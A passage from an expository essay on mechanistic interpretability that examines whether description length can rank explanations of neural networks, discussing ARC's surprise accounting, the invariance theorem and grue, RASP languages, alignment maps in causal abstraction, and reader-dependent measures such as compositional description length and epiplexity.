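The formula has the same shape as a two-part code. When a reader asked in the comments how the two differ, the author replied that MDL selects a model for a dataset, whereas surprise accounting evaluates explanations of an existing model. Given the 256 outputs as data, MDL would select a far simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, but this circuit doesn't explain why the original behaves as it does. Similarly, surprise accounting would reject the arithmetic rule as an explanation of a modular-addition network, because the rule doesn't make it any less surprising that these particular weights produce correct sums.

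The first term is 23 bits because about one random circuit in 2²³ has the whole pattern, so it is also not the length of a written explanation. It depends on what counts as a random circuit, which ARC calls the reference class.

Another reader asked why noticing the OR gate takes only 1 bit. The author answered that this came from a somewhat arbitrary decision to consider only AND and OR gates. The calculation implicitly compares the circuit with others in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each gate input has a NOT half the time. The author called this arbitrariness an obstacle to making the theory precise, and added that ARC was preparing a paper on the subject but had not resolved the core problem.

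The choice can change which explanation wins. Suppose the reference class had four equally likely kinds of gate instead of two. Noticing the OR would take 2 bits, and so would each match between a gate and its partner. The table applies both classes to circuits of different sizes, built in the same way, and gives the total surprise in bits:

| Inputs | Combinations | OR only, two kinds of gate | Full pattern, two kinds | OR only, four kinds of gate | Full pattern, four kinds |
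|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 7.6 | 11 | 8.6 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 14.3 | 14 | 15.3 | 19 |
| 8 | 256 | 107.3 | 23 | 108.3 | 31 |

With eight inputs, the full pattern easily beats the shorter explanation in either reference class. For the same five-input circuit, it beats the shorter explanation by 0.3 bits in one class and falls short by 3.7 bits in the other. With four inputs, it falls short in both, even though only the full pattern shows that the output must be TRUE. MDL also tends to favour a rougher account when there are few cases to explain. ARC also wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes or use subjective ones, which would leave even more to judgement.

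### Surprise in trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, applies surprise accounting to trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Many process a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The simplest case that ARC works through has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick out the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its output follows a different linear formula in each of six regions of possible inputs, and ARC checked the regions one by one:

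- The signs of the 10 parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size, take 14 bits.
- In four regions, which of two coefficients is larger takes 4 bits.
- In the other two regions, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, which takes 22 bits.

From these facts, ARC could calculate the error rate almost exactly, so the total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. It thinks the two numbers plausibly match here, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but it did not measure the optimisation separately.

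Checking a much deeper network region by region would not count as understanding it, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon take more bits than the weights.

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. It has also made a serious attempt to understand one with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, which is 95.3 per cent accurate. Five of the neurons approximately track the largest number seen so far, in some cases leaving out one recent number. ARC extended this idea to design a network by hand that reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design, so it still does not know how the trained network does the task. Some readers then found formulas that closely fit parts of the network's activity. The post's author encouraged them but pointed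 out that ARC's standard requires deriving such relationships from the weights, not just observing them.

ARC now puts less emphasis on full understanding. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a 2025 shift towards the more concrete goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its weights more accurately than one could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Under this goal, explanations are compared by accuracy and computing time, as compact proofs are, and description length is no longer a criterion. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on predicting very rare outputs, reports that methods that use a network's internals beat naive sampling.

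For one family of simple networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that outperforms sampling. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and an estimator needs information about that structure. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its members suggests that the best way to convey this information is probably some form of compression, which would make description length relevant again. The same member acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

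ARC's executive director, who rejoined in 2026, describes its programme in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director estimates about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

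## How does the choice of encoding language change which explanation is simplest?

Suppose a unit in a trained network reads two inputs, each either on or off. The unit comes on when one input is on and stays off when neither is, and the data never contain both inputs on at once. Two explanations then fit perfectly. The unit might compute OR, which is true when at least one input is on, or XOR, which is true when exactly one is. MDL should favour the shorter explanation, but which one is shorter depends on the gates in the encoding language:

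| Gates in the language | Length of OR | Length of XOR |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 1 gate | 4 gates |
| XOR, AND | 3 gates | 1 gate |

Textbooks on electronics usually start from AND, OR and NOT, so XOR has to be written in terms of those gates, as "(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)". Algebraists often prefer XOR and AND, which work like addition and multiplication modulo 2. In that language OR is the longer expression, "A XOR B XOR (A AND B)".

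A researcher can break the tie by switching both inputs on by hand. More data of the same kind can't break it. If the unit comes on, it computes OR, and if it stays off, it computes XOR. Counting gates can't settle the question, because the gate counts don't depend on how the unit behaves.

Smaller versions of this problem have already come up. The number of components in APD depended on how many bits were allowed for an attribution (α), and ARC's surprise totals depended on which circuits count as random. There is a mathematical limit on how much description lengths can differ between two languages, but it is loose.

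### The invariance theorem

The limit concerns Kolmogorov complexity. Write K_U(s) for the length of the shortest program in language U that produces the string s. A language is universal if one can write any program in it, including an interpreter, which is a program that runs programs from another language. Let c(U, V) be the length of the shortest interpreter for V written in U. Then for every string s,

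K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + c(U, V)

Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest program for s in V gives a program in U that produces s, so the shortest program for s in U can't be longer than this combined program. The interpreter is the same for every string, so changing the language changes complexity by at most a constant. Mathematicians call this result the invariance theorem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, credits Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin as independent founders of the field, and notes that Solomonoff's first proposal already indicated this invariance.

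The consequence for rankings follows directly. Suppose explanation A is shorter than explanation B in language U, by a gap of G bits. Moving to V can lengthen A by at most c(V, U) and shorten B by at most c(U, V). A is therefore certain to stay shorter only if

G > c(U, V) + c(V, U)

If each interpreter takes 500 bits, the theorem guarantees that the order stays the same only when the gap exceeds 1,000 bits. With a smaller gap, the order may reverse.

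Short explanations rarely differ in length by that much. In ARC's circuit with eight inputs, the full pattern beat the shorter explanation by 84 bits. In the experiment on matched parentheses and brackets, a flawed network beat a perfect one by 243 bits under MDL. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language would be far longer than either difference. The theorem is more useful for large objects. The neuron-by-neuron description of the 67-million-parameter model takes about 1.07 billion bits, so an explanation half that long would still be shorter after a switch between any two languages with interpreters of ordinary size.

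In other applications, the constant that bounds the difference between two languages' description lengths matters less as data accumulate. Sterkenburg points out that if we fix two languages and then study an ever longer sequence, its complexities per symbol in the two languages converge. But a finished network doesn't grow, and Sterkenburg adds that if we choose the languages after we are given a particular string, its complexities in the two can differ by any amount.

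Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short program in an ordinary language, U_nice, so it takes about a million bits. In a second language, U_bad, the program "0" prints that exact record, and a program that starts with "1" runs the rest of its bits in U_nice. U_bad is universal, and ordinary programs need only one more bit than in U_nice, but the record now takes a single bit.

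The theorem also covers only universal languages, which excludes most codes that researchers use for networks. A code that lists active features and their values cannot include an interpreter for another code, so the difference between the two codes' description lengths can grow with the data. In an earlier example, coding two related features separately took 0.938 bits per input and coding them jointly took 0.680, a difference of 258,000 bits over a million inputs.

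The language-dependent constant matters more here than the common objection that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A researcher usually compares a short list of written explanations and can count the bits in each. If somebody later finds a shorter way to write one, the researcher can rank them again. But even someone who knew the exact Kolmogorov complexity of every explanation in every language would still have to choose a language before ranking them.

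### "Grue" and the search for a natural language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in ordinary words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* defines an object as "grue" if it is green and observed before 2010, or blue and not observed before 2010. Every emerald examined before 2010 was both green and grue. The evidence therefore fitted "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the first implies that every emerald found later is green and the second that it is blue.

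"Green" seems simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman also defined "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before 2010 and bleen otherwise, and would think "green" the more complicated word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), Goodman's puzzle is that learning from experience requires us to distinguish predicates we may extend to new cases from those we may not.

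OR and XOR are a small version of green and grue because they agree on every case in the data and differ on the missing one, where both inputs are on. Unlike someone in 2009, who could not yet inspect the emeralds of 2010, a researcher can test the missing case now by switching both inputs on.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies Goodman's point to programming languages. Solomonoff proposed predicting the next symbol of a sequence by giving more weight to continuations that short programs produce. After ten zeros, we would like this method to predict another zero. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with different basic operations, which Neth calls "gruesome", the second program is shorter, so the prediction changes.

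Defenders of Solomonoff's method answer the worry about language choice by pointing out that, given enough data, predictors based on different universal languages almost surely converge. They answer the objection that these predictors can't be computed by proposing computable approximations. Neth argues that the two replies don't work together. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing whichever of two symbols the predictor rates less likely. A program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never does better on it than guessing. Two approximations can fail on different sequences of this kind, so they may disagree forever. Anyone who uses a computable version therefore loses the guarantee that the choice of language stops mattering.

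Perhaps some languages are more natural than others. Müller tried to make this precise by comparing how easily the two languages in the coin-toss example can imitate each other. U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading one bit, but U_nice needs the whole million-bit record to imitate U_bad. In general, unnatural languages might be those that are hard for other languages to imitate.

To turn this into a measure, Müller imagined a random walk between languages. It starts at a universal language, which reads random bits. After each bit, the language behaves like some other language, and the walk moves there if that language is also universal. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each language in the long run, those shares would be natural weights, and U_bad would get very little weight.

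Müller proved that no stable shares exist for the set of all universal languages. The proof builds an endless chain of languages, each of which very probably leads to the next, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least a 28 per cent chance of never coming back. Some smaller sets of languages do have stable shares, but someone must choose the set. Renaming the outputs by any computable one-to-one rule turns a suitable set into another that works equally well. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the constant will fail because of this freedom to rename.

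Sterkenburg raises a separate doubt about whether shortness explains why Solomonoff's method works. The predictors work on every computable pattern because each gives every such pattern at least some minimum weight. The same predictors can be written in other forms that have no link to short programs, and they are still guaranteed to work. If that is right, the theory offers no independent reason to think that the shortest explanation of a network is the true one.

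### Languages modelled on transformers

There may be no natural language for everything, but there could be a suitable one for a particular kind of network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed a language called RASP in 2021 for transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. It has no loops. Its basic operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do:

- "Select" compares positions in a sequence and picks out the ones that each position should read from, as attention does.
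- "Aggregate" averages the values at the selected positions.
- Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as neuron layers do.

Some programs are surprisingly short in RASP. A RASP program can sort a list of different numbers by having each position count how many numbers are smaller than its own, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. One attention step does the counting and another moves the numbers. In an ordinary language without a built-in sort, a programmer would need nested loops or a cleverer algorithm.

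In 2023, Zhou and colleagues introduced RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP that leaves out operations they thought transformers would struggle to learn, including most arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will tend to handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

Copying a sequence shows how RASP-L differs from ordinary code. In Python, the same one-line program copies any list, whether or not it contains repeats. A RASP-L program can easily copy a list without repeats by finding the token it just wrote in the original list and writing the one that follows. This method fails when tokens repeat, because the same token may be followed by different tokens in different places. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers trained on short lists could copy longer ones only when no token was repeated, a difference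 that the length of the Python program doesn't predict.

This is the best evidence that a language taken from the architecture can be more informative about a network than a general-purpose one. However, researchers already knew of several tasks on which transformers fail to generalize to longer inputs, so the restrictions in RASP-L were not a blind prediction. Two languages for the same architecture can also differ on which tasks are simple. Checking whether a string has an odd number of ones is easy in RASP, where a program can count the ones and take the remainder after dividing by two, but it is hard in RASP-L.

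The modular-addition network suggests why such a language might also help with explanations. The arithmetic rule was much shorter than the rotation account, but only in a language that already had a remainder operation, which a transformer lacks. In a language with lookup tables, products and weighted sums, the arithmetic rule would have to define the remainder using those operations, and the rotation account might then be shorter. The rotation account would still need to be tested against the network's activations.

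### The cost of the translator

Before testing an algorithm against a network, a researcher has to specify an alignment map, which states which activations correspond to which of the algorithm's variables. The map translates between two languages, like the interpreter in the invariance theorem, but researchers seldom count its bits toward the explanation's length.

Causal abstraction is a common framework for testing such a match. Take a network that completes "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it answers with the other name. The test goes as follows:

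1. Run the network on one sentence and stop at a chosen layer.
2. Use the map to locate the part of the activations that stands for the variable.
3. Replace that part with its value from another sentence, translate the result back into activations, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the answer matches what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. This looks like a demanding test, since it intervenes inside the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it is worthless if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They make five assumptions:

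- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with text.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task matches, with perfect accuracy, every network that solves it. This is probably because, if the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from scratch. After a swap, the map can produce whichever activations lead to the required answer. The map then implements the algorithm itself, and the algorithm may have nothing to do with how the network works.

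Sutter and colleagues also tested this result by training maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the one about the mango. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more had learned the task. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm still matched models of every size, and it matched untrained models with random weights perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task only at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy from the start.

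The same happened with a small network that had to judge whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps, which only rotate the activations, became much less accurate in the third layer. An earlier study had reported the same pattern, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in early layers. With nonlinear maps, the pattern disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complicated map, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent even for an untrained network.

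The usual comparison leaves out the map from an algorithm to the network, which can take far more bits to specify than the algorithm itself. The algorithm for the mango sentence might take 50 bits to state. The 410-million-parameter model represents each token with 1,024 numbers per layer. If the algorithm's variable corresponds to a single direction, specifying that direction takes 1,023 numbers, or about 16,000 bits at 16 bits each. A full rotation has 523,776 free numbers and takes about 8.4 million bits. Choosing between two algorithms because one is 10 bits shorter makes little sense if their maps differ by thousands of bits.

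Sutter and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about how networks store information, researchers have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. One way to balance them is to use a two-part code, which adds up the bits needed to describe the algorithm, the map and the remaining errors. A more elaborate map would then shorten the total only if it saved more bits on errors than it added. But someone would still have to choose a code for maps, and a code that describes rotations in few bits will favour different explanations from one that describes nonlinear functions in few bits.

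Gauderis and colleagues define description length using two terms. One counts the bits needed to describe a network's parts and wiring, and the other counts the bits needed to connect those parts to human concepts. Rewriting the network in a shorter form improves the explanation only if the first term falls by at least as much as the second rises. A rewrite that replaces parts that line up linearly with concepts with nonlinear ones could fail this condition. They acknowledge that the second term depends on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly define an explanation's description length relative to a background theory, so the length of the same explanation can vary between readers.

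A map can also be tested on new inputs, which doesn't require choosing a code for maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. A map that memorises names needs more bits for every name it covers, so this test detects much the same fault as a bit count would. It doesn't detect every fault, because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

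The other option is to limit the map instead of counting its bits. Researchers usually require it to be linear. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that also can't lengthen any vector, so they can't amplify faint signals.

Linearity is a substantial assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reviews a dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive and others think they may be too restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a clearly nonlinear way, but at the time of that review, nobody had found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

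*Parasite Features* (2026) supports the worry that linear maps are too permissive. Its experiments show that a linear map can combine causally unrelated features so that they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one task, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such a parasite doesn't prove that the real feature is absent, since the network might store it nonlinearly.

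### Making a ranking harder to reverse

The simplest precaution is to fix the encoding language before looking at the network. This rules out languages tailored to the data, like U_bad, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen language is a good one. Two people who both take this precaution could still choose different explanations for the unit with two inputs. Someone who fixed AND, OR and NOT in advance would choose OR, while someone who fixed XOR and AND would choose XOR.

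One reason to prefer a particular language is that its primitives come from the network's architecture. Suppose the unit belongs to a network whose neurons sum weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. We can then count neurons instead of gates. A third explanation, that the output is just the sum of the inputs, also fits the data. Under this explanation, the output would be 2 if both inputs were on.

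| Architecture | OR | XOR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs reach the output only through neurons | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 1 neuron |
| Inputs can also bypass the neurons | 1 neuron | 1 neuron | 0 neurons |

The count now reflects what the network can easily compute, and it adds a candidate explanation that came from neither set of gates. But it still changes when the architecture changes in a way that has little to do with the task, such as adding a bypass. Transformers have these bypasses, so OR and XOR would be equally simple and the plain sum would be simplest. Gauderis and colleagues also point out that one can often flatten a computation from several layers into one, or spread it over more, so layers and neurons need not be the right units of explanation.

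Charging for definitions narrows the disagreement between languages. If a network has 100 such units, a sender can define a missing gate once and then use its name, at a cost of one gate per use:

| Language | OR, no definition | XOR, no definition | OR, with definition | XOR, with definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 100 | 400 | 100 | 104 |
| XOR, AND | 300 | 100 | 103 | 100 |

Without definitions, each language appears to favour its own built-in gate overwhelmingly. With them, the gaps shrink to 4 and 3 gates, the lengths of the definitions. Which explanation is shorter still depends on the language, even with a million units, because once the definitions are in place both explanations need one gate per unit. Counting the length of each definition once therefore stops a built-in gate's advantage from growing with the number of units, but it doesn't determine which gates should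 be built in.

Reporting the ranking under several languages also helps, because an explanation that is shortest in all of them has better support than one that is shortest in only one. ARC's full pattern, for example, ranked first for the eight-input circuit under both reference classes. No explanation can be shortest in every possible language, because for any two explanations someone can build a language in which the longer one has a one-symbol name. A sensible comparison would therefore keep to languages that researchers already use for other purposes and that have short interpreters for one another. Müller's asymmetry is not a complete measure of naturalness, but it helps identify a language like U_bad, which other languages can simulate only with a long interpreter.

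When the simplest explanation depends on which reasonable language is used, the best response is an experiment. The competing explanations are too close to separate by length, but the researcher can look for an intervention on which their predictions differ. For the unit with two inputs, setting both to 1 is enough, because the output is then 1 under OR, 0 under XOR and 2 under the plain sum. A larger network may need many trials, some of which will put it in states that it never reaches by itself. Those trials still show how its parts work, even if they have no bearing on its normal behaviour.

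Interventions inside a network need an alignment map. The researcher has to fix this map before the trial that decides between the explanations, because otherwise one could adjust it to suit either of them. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes three further safeguards against maps made complicated enough to pass the test. Each of the algorithm's variables must correspond to a separate group of the system's variables. The test penalises maps that ignore a real causal influence. Researchers also intervene on several variables at once, because changing one at a time can miss interactions. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

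Two explanations may also agree, under an agreed map, on the result of every intervention that anyone can carry out. Their lengths can still differ, but only because they are worded differently, and the better choice is then the one its readers can use.

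## Can the code be chosen so that short explanations are ones people understand?

A short explanation can be hard to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file takes fewer bits than the document inside it but doesn't obviously help anyone understand the document. Description length will favour understandable explanations only if the code gives short strings to what people find easy.

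### Three kinds of simplicity

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three kinds of simplicity: number of entities, description length, and length of the shortest program (Kolmogorov complexity). These can rank explanations differently even in a small case, such as the earlier network that labels the numbers from 0 to 999. One explanation is a table of all 1,000 answers. Another gives the threshold of 500, the exception for multiples of 17, and the four numbers that break these rules.

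| Explanation | Entities | Description length | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 1 | 1,000 bits | at most about 110 bits |
| Rules and strays | 6 | 70 bits | at most about 70 bits |

Counting entities favours the table, because a table counts as one entity however long it is. Description length favours the rules by 930 bits. Kolmogorov complexity hardly separates the two, because a program can store the rules, apply them to every number and print the table. If the loop that does this takes 40 bits, the table needs at most 110 bits. The same is true of any table that a rule can generate, so Kolmogorov complexity never counts heavily against such a table.

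Ayonrinde and Jaburi count description length relative to what the reader already knows, so a reader who had never heard of multiples would need a definition, which might add 30 bits to the rules. The rules would still be far shorter than the table, but if the two lengths were closer, the definition could make the table the shorter explanation.

### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several signs that an explanation is true. A mechanistic explanation must first be testable and trace a chain of causes. Among explanations that meet both conditions, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

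A fruitful explanation predicts things that nobody had observed when it was written. The rules above predict that the network will answer yes to 1,000, whereas the table has no entry for it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. If k counts bits and the logarithm is to base 2, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. Being hard to vary then means that no small edit shortens the two-part message. Deleting the exception for multiples of 17, for example, would save 15 bits but add 29 corrections at about 10 bits each. Simplicity is therefore part of this virtue as well.

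They use research on conspiracy theories to illustrate the danger of neglecting simplicity. These theories often explain odd facts that the official story does not, but only by adding one special assumption after another.

They give full marks for simplicity only to methods that use description length or Kolmogorov complexity. Methods that merely count entities, such as circuit analysis, get a middle mark, and an SAE judged by its number of active features would deserve no more than that. They list simplicity among the virtues that researchers often neglect, and they consider how best to define it an open question.

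They also credit description length with solving three problems for SAEs: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of dictionary size, and the lack of a unique explanation. This overstates its success. The conclusion about splitting depended on coding each feature separately, the best dictionary size changes with the tolerance, and two training runs with the same settings can produce explanations with equal description lengths.

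### Adding the reader's cost

As mentioned earlier, Gauderis and colleagues count the bits needed to connect a network's parts to human concepts as well as those needed to describe the network. They call the total compositional description length:

total = wiring + parts + interpretation

The wiring is the diagram of what connects to what, and the parts are the functions in the diagram's boxes. Both depend only on the network, so a computer can search for shorter descriptions of them, but the effort needed to interpret them varies from reader to reader.

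They work out the wiring and parts for a small linear classifier that takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each wire or box takes 16.

| Decomposition | Wires and boxes | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Hidden layer shared by animals and colours | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Hidden layer for animals only | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |
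| No hidden layer, separate matrices | 7 | 128 | 1,136 |

Gauderis and colleagues stop at 1,744 bits, where the diagram shows that the network handles animals and colours separately. The last row takes their example one step further. The animal path has two matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, so a single smaller matrix can replace both. This saves another 608 bits, but it removes the four hidden signals, so the explanation no longer follows the network's steps. If those signals stood for things like fur and feathers, the reader has also lost a useful step.

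Under their parsimony criterion, such a rewrite is worth making only if

bits saved on wiring and parts ≥ bits added to interpretation

Suppose a network has eight parts, each of which detects one familiar concept. Describing each part takes 100 bits and describing its wire takes 16, for a total of 928 bits. Naming a concept from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so interpreting the eight parts adds 80 bits. A rewrite does the same job with six parts, or 696 bits, but each new part responds to a mixture of four concepts. Describing a mixture takes four names at 10 bits each and four strengths at 5 bits each, or 60 bits per part.

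| Version | Wiring and parts | Interpretation for a newcomer | Newcomer's total | Interpretation for an expert | Expert's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight familiar concepts | 928 | 80 | 1,008 | 80 | 1,008 |
| Six mixtures | 696 | 360 | 1,056 | 60 | 756 |

For a newcomer, the rewrite saves 232 bits on the network but adds 280 to the interpretation, so the explanation gets longer overall. An expert who has worked with these mixtures for years may have a name for each one, also 10 bits long. For that reader, the rewrite shortens the explanation by a quarter.

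### How much the guarantee covers

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is an upper bound on the length of the explanation itself:

length of the explanation ≤ wiring + parts + interpretation

Anyone who has the wiring, the parts and the rules for interpreting them can work out the explanation, so the shortest statement of it can't need more bits than these three together. The proposal is to minimise this total because nobody can measure the length of the shortest statement directly.

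However, lowering an upper bound need not lower the quantity it bounds. Suppose one decomposition has an explanation of 50 bits and a bound of 100, while another has an explanation of 60 bits and a bound of 80. Someone who minimises the bound will choose the longer explanation. The bound of 80 would prove that the second explanation is shorter only if the first took more than 80 bits, and nobody knows the true lengths.

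The bound can also be very loose. "One part scores animals and another scores colours" might take 100 bits in a language that has those words, compared with 1,744 bits for the wiring and parts of the classifier it describes. With a gap that large, lowering the bound by 80 bits is weak evidence about the sentence's length. The parsimony criterion doesn't close the gap, because it only rearranges the condition under which the bound falls.

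Gauderis and colleagues suggest making compression reliable by choosing a code that matches the reader. If this code gives one decomposition a shorter string than another, the reader should find the first at least as easy to interpret. Successful compression then never makes interpretation harder, so the criterion always holds. They expect such a code to favour decompositions that are sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical.

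The guarantee is valid, but it assumes most of what one would want to prove. To know that a code has this property, a researcher must already know which decompositions the reader finds easier. In the example above, no single code can suit both readers, because the newcomer's code has to give the shorter string to the eight concepts and the expert's has to give it to the six mixtures. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the simple code in their classifier example doesn't have the property.

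They reply that their proofs don't assume that a network has an understandable explanation. If the parts of a network have no simpler interpretation, a search using a code of this kind will find no shorter decomposition, and that failure would be useful information. But a search can also fail because the code doesn't match the reader, or because the search missed a shorter decomposition. A successful compression under a mismatched code would be worse, because it would look like progress.

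They also offer a weaker reading, in which the code reflects a hope, rather than a belief, that the network is interpretable. If the hope is wrong, they point out, the code is merely inefficient. That is a minor problem when transmitting data, but an inefficient code may rank explanations in the wrong order.

Making the parts shorter can also require more connections between them. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be split into small pieces with only a few inputs each, and that the number of pieces grows only polynomially with the number of inputs to the function. This rules out exponential growth, but there can still be too many pieces for a person to understand. If the number of pieces grew with the square of the number of inputs, a network with 1,000 inputs would need about a million pieces.

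### Explanatory optimism

Gauderis and colleagues connect compression to understanding through a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

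The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, which matter to a network's computation but which no amount of help would make understandable to people. A network may use many concepts that people don't have yet but could learn with enough time, good explanations and memory aids, and these are not alien. If most of a network's important concepts were alien, mechanistic interpretability could not succeed.

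Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for the conjecture and invite others to prove or refute it. If it is true, it still doesn't justify ranking explanations by length, because it implies that an understandable explanation exists, not that the shortest one is understandable. For instance, a newcomer might do better with the eight familiar concepts even if all six mixtures are learnable.

### Readers with limited time

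A person may also know every term in a short explanation and still be unable to follow it, because working through it takes too long. Ordinary description length ignores this work. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a version of the two-part code that limits it. Out of all programs that finish within T steps, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

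where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. They call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity. It measures how much structure an observer with that much computing time can find. The second term, which they call time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer.

The time limit can make a large difference. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of perhaps 100 bits into a string of perhaps a million bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. With unlimited time, the string takes little more than 100 bits to describe, because one can search for the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer who lacks the seed and can run only fast programs, the string contains nearly a million bits of entropy and almost no structure.

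They also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells that update together. Each cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so naming any one of them takes 8 bits. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict it after 48 updates:

- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. An even number of updates therefore just shifts the row, and the models quickly learned to predict it.
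- Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.
- Under rule 54, the models kept improving as they trained, and the data had high epiplexity.

The explanations "apply rule 15 48 times" and "apply rule 30 48 times" are equally short and accurate. But a person can see at a glance what rule 15 will do, while rule 30 has no known shortcut and takes 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates to work out by hand.

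Gauderis and colleagues mention epiplexity as a possible way to model human readers better. One could adapt the idea by ranking only the explanations that a reader can follow within a fixed number of steps. Epiplexity itself could not rank these explanations, because it measures how much there is to learn from a dataset. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks, and one of their two methods typically gives a figure several times larger than the other. Such estimates are accurate enough to compare datasets, but not explanations that differ by a few dozen bits. No one knows how to convert a limit on a computer's steps into a limit on human effort, either.

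Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* suggests another requirement, local decodability: a reader should be able to look up one part of an explanation without decoding all of it. A zip file usually fails this test. A dictionary whose features make sense separately passes it, but takes extra bits. In the earlier example of two features that often occur together, making each one readable alone took an extra 0.258 bits per input.

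### Evidence from people and language models

No one appears to have tested directly whether explanations that take fewer bits are easier for people to understand. Researchers have instead tested sparsity, which is only one component of description length, with mixed results.

People generally find SAE features clearer than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of both from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random SAE features 52.8. SAE features that belonged to circuits averaged 62.3 for one task and 81.5 for another, so interpretability also depended on which features were chosen. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) also found SAE directions more interpretable than neurons, using an automated measure. But directions from K-means, a standard clustering method, scored higher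 than both.

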